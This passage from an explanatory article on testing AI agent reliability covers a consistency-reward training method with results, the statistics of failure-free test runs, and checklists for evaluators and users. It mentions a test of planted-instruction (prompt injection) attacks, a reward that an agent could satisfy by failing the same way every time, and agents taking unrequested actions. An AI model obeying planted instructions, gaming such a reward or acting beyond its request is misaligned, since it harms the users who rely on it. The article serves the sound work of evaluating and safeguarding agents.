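Developers can also try to reduce the variation itself. In October 2026, researchers at the software company SAP proposed a way to reward an agent for behaving the same way each time. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, start two runs from the same situation s and add up how much their actions disagree:

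U(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ × d(aₜ, a′ₜ) ]

At step t, the two runs take actions aₜ and a′ₜ. A language model compares them and sets d to 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The factor γ is below 1, so later disagreements count for less. E denotes the average over many pairs of runs. A small network learns to estimate U from the history of a run, and training then rewards the agent for reaching situations where U is low. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task.

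The researchers measured variation as the standard deviation of an agent's progress over eight runs of a task, divided by its average progress. These are the results for two sizes of Qwen-2.5 model.

| Test | Model size | Variation, before and after | Average progress, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 3 billion parameters | 0.86 → 0.43 | 0.29 → 0.36 |
| ToolSandbox | 7 billion | 0.36 → 0.27 | 0.56 → 0.56 |
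| τ²-bench | 3 billion | 1.25 → 0.92 | 0.24 → 0.33 |
| τ²-bench | 7 billion | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.31 → 0.35 |

Variation fell in three of the four cases, in one of them by half. But each test had only eight tasks, and the measure divides variation by average progress, so it falls when an agent makes more progress, even if its results are just as spread out. In a direct comparison of the 7-billion-parameter model's actions, disagreement between runs fell by 53 per cent on ToolSandbox but didn't change on τ²-bench.

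The reward can make an agent fail more consistently, as one τ²-bench task shows. Judging by the published averages, the agent completed this task in three of eight runs before training and one of eight afterwards. Its score on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.56, because it now failed nearly every time. An agent that always failed in exactly the same way would earn the highest possible reward. Abichandani and colleagues think their agents avoided this because training started from a model that already made reasonable progress. When they added a reward for progress in one test, variation increased.

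An agent's mistakes are easier to find when they are consistent. If an agent always reads dates the American way, checking one French receipt reveals the problem, and one line in the instructions may fix it. But if it does so on only one receipt in fifty, somebody has to check them all.

### What a clean test can promise

The 3/n rule for test runs without a failure has a short derivation. If each run has an independent chance p of failing, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

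p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A company that has watched an agent complete 300 runs without a failure can't tell from those runs whether the agent will never fail or will fail 100 times a day.

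Even this modest guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the runs are independent. Repeats of one task often aren't. When Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's automatic check, it ran 72 planted-instruction scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the Claude models. If those 720 runs were independent, the attack success rate is below 0.4 per cent. If all ten attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, there are effectively only 72 independent results, and the upper limit is about 4 per cent.

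The tester also has to notice every failure. If the test catches only half of them, the true limit on the failure rate is twice as high. A tester who checks only for the message "Expense saved" would count a receipt wrongly filed under 3 April as a success.

Finally, the test conditions have to match those in which the agent will be used. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, tie any claim about an agent to one exact combination of model, harness, tools, access rights and environment. A model update, a new tool or wider access can invalidate the claim. Live websites are harder to manage because they can change without the agent's owner knowing.

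Testing a software limit takes far less effort. If the agent's account isn't allowed to delete files, a tester can sign in to that account and try to delete one. A single successful deletion shows that the limit doesn't work, while a refusal will apply however the agent tries to delete the file, until somebody changes the account. For rare but serious harms, removing access is usually more practical than doing 30,000 test runs.

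### A procedure for evaluators

1. Define failure before testing, including side effects, and record the exact model, harness, tools and access rights. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, changes such as a model update or wider access can void or narrow a claim.
2. Attack the software limits directly, because a single success disproves them.
3. Use many different tasks before repeating any of them, and report the 3/n limit next to the success rate. The 72 scenarios show how much repeats can flatter a result.
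4. Try any monitor on about 50 tasks, with and without intervention, and count both the rescued and the spoiled runs. Vasudev and colleagues' predictor looked excellent until it started to intervene.
5. If safety depends on human approval, put a dangerous request late in a long session. Anthropic's testers refused about one in twenty at that point.
6. Repeat the affected tests after every update, and at regular intervals if the agent uses live websites.

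### A procedure for users

1. Spell out the request, since clearer instructions made agents more reliable in repeated runs.
2. Give the agent its own account with only the access that the task needs. For expenses, let it save drafts and submit them yourself.
3. Choose "never" for anything the task doesn't require. In Yan's experiment, people who chose "ask" approved two thirds of the unrequested actions.
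4. Keep approval prompts for the few actions that nobody can undo. Before agreeing to send a file, find out what the agent put in it.
5. Make a copy of anything the agent could damage.
6. Open the finished record and compare it with the original. No permission, prompt or plan described here would have caught the wrong date on the hotel receipt.
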